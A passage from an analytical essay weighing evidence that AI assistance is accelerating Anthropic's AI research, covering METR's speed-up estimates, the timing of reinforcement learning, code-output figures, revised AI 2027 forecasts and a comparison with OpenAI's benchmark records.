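The finding about compute does not completely rule out RL, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pre-training to RL while the total grew at its usual rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by thezvi, recounts that METR had access to data on both stages and on compute in each domain, so METR may well have checked. The public cannot check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly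 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

The size of the speed-up depends on how it is measured. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the index favours easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually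 slow.

Evidence about individual researchers is harder still to convert into a rate of progress, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, up to 12 times, in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

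The assessment changed some forecasts. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within a week. All six of its authors now expect an AI system in 2027 that can match the best human AI researchers. They calculate that if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Globaia also cites writers at Scheme, who object that a one-time jump from a bigger training run fits the scores just as well as a process in which each improvement speeds up the next.

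In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered an explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that again involves RL. On this account, the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no similar change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the effect of large-scale RL arriving there a year later.

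Epoch AI's table supports the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already raised the score by 7.5 points in February 2025. Any later effect of RL would therefore have to come from scaling it up or doing it better, rather than from starting to use it.

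A late start at Anthropic also cannot explain why OpenAI didn't slow down. OpenAI's models set ten of the 13 records in Epoch AI's reasoning series, including almost all of those between GPT-5 and April 2026. AI assistance isn't an obvious explanation for that period either, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and its report doesn't cover OpenAI. AI assistance is a better explanation for Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026 than for OpenAI's pace the winter before, when the effects of parity might first have appeared.
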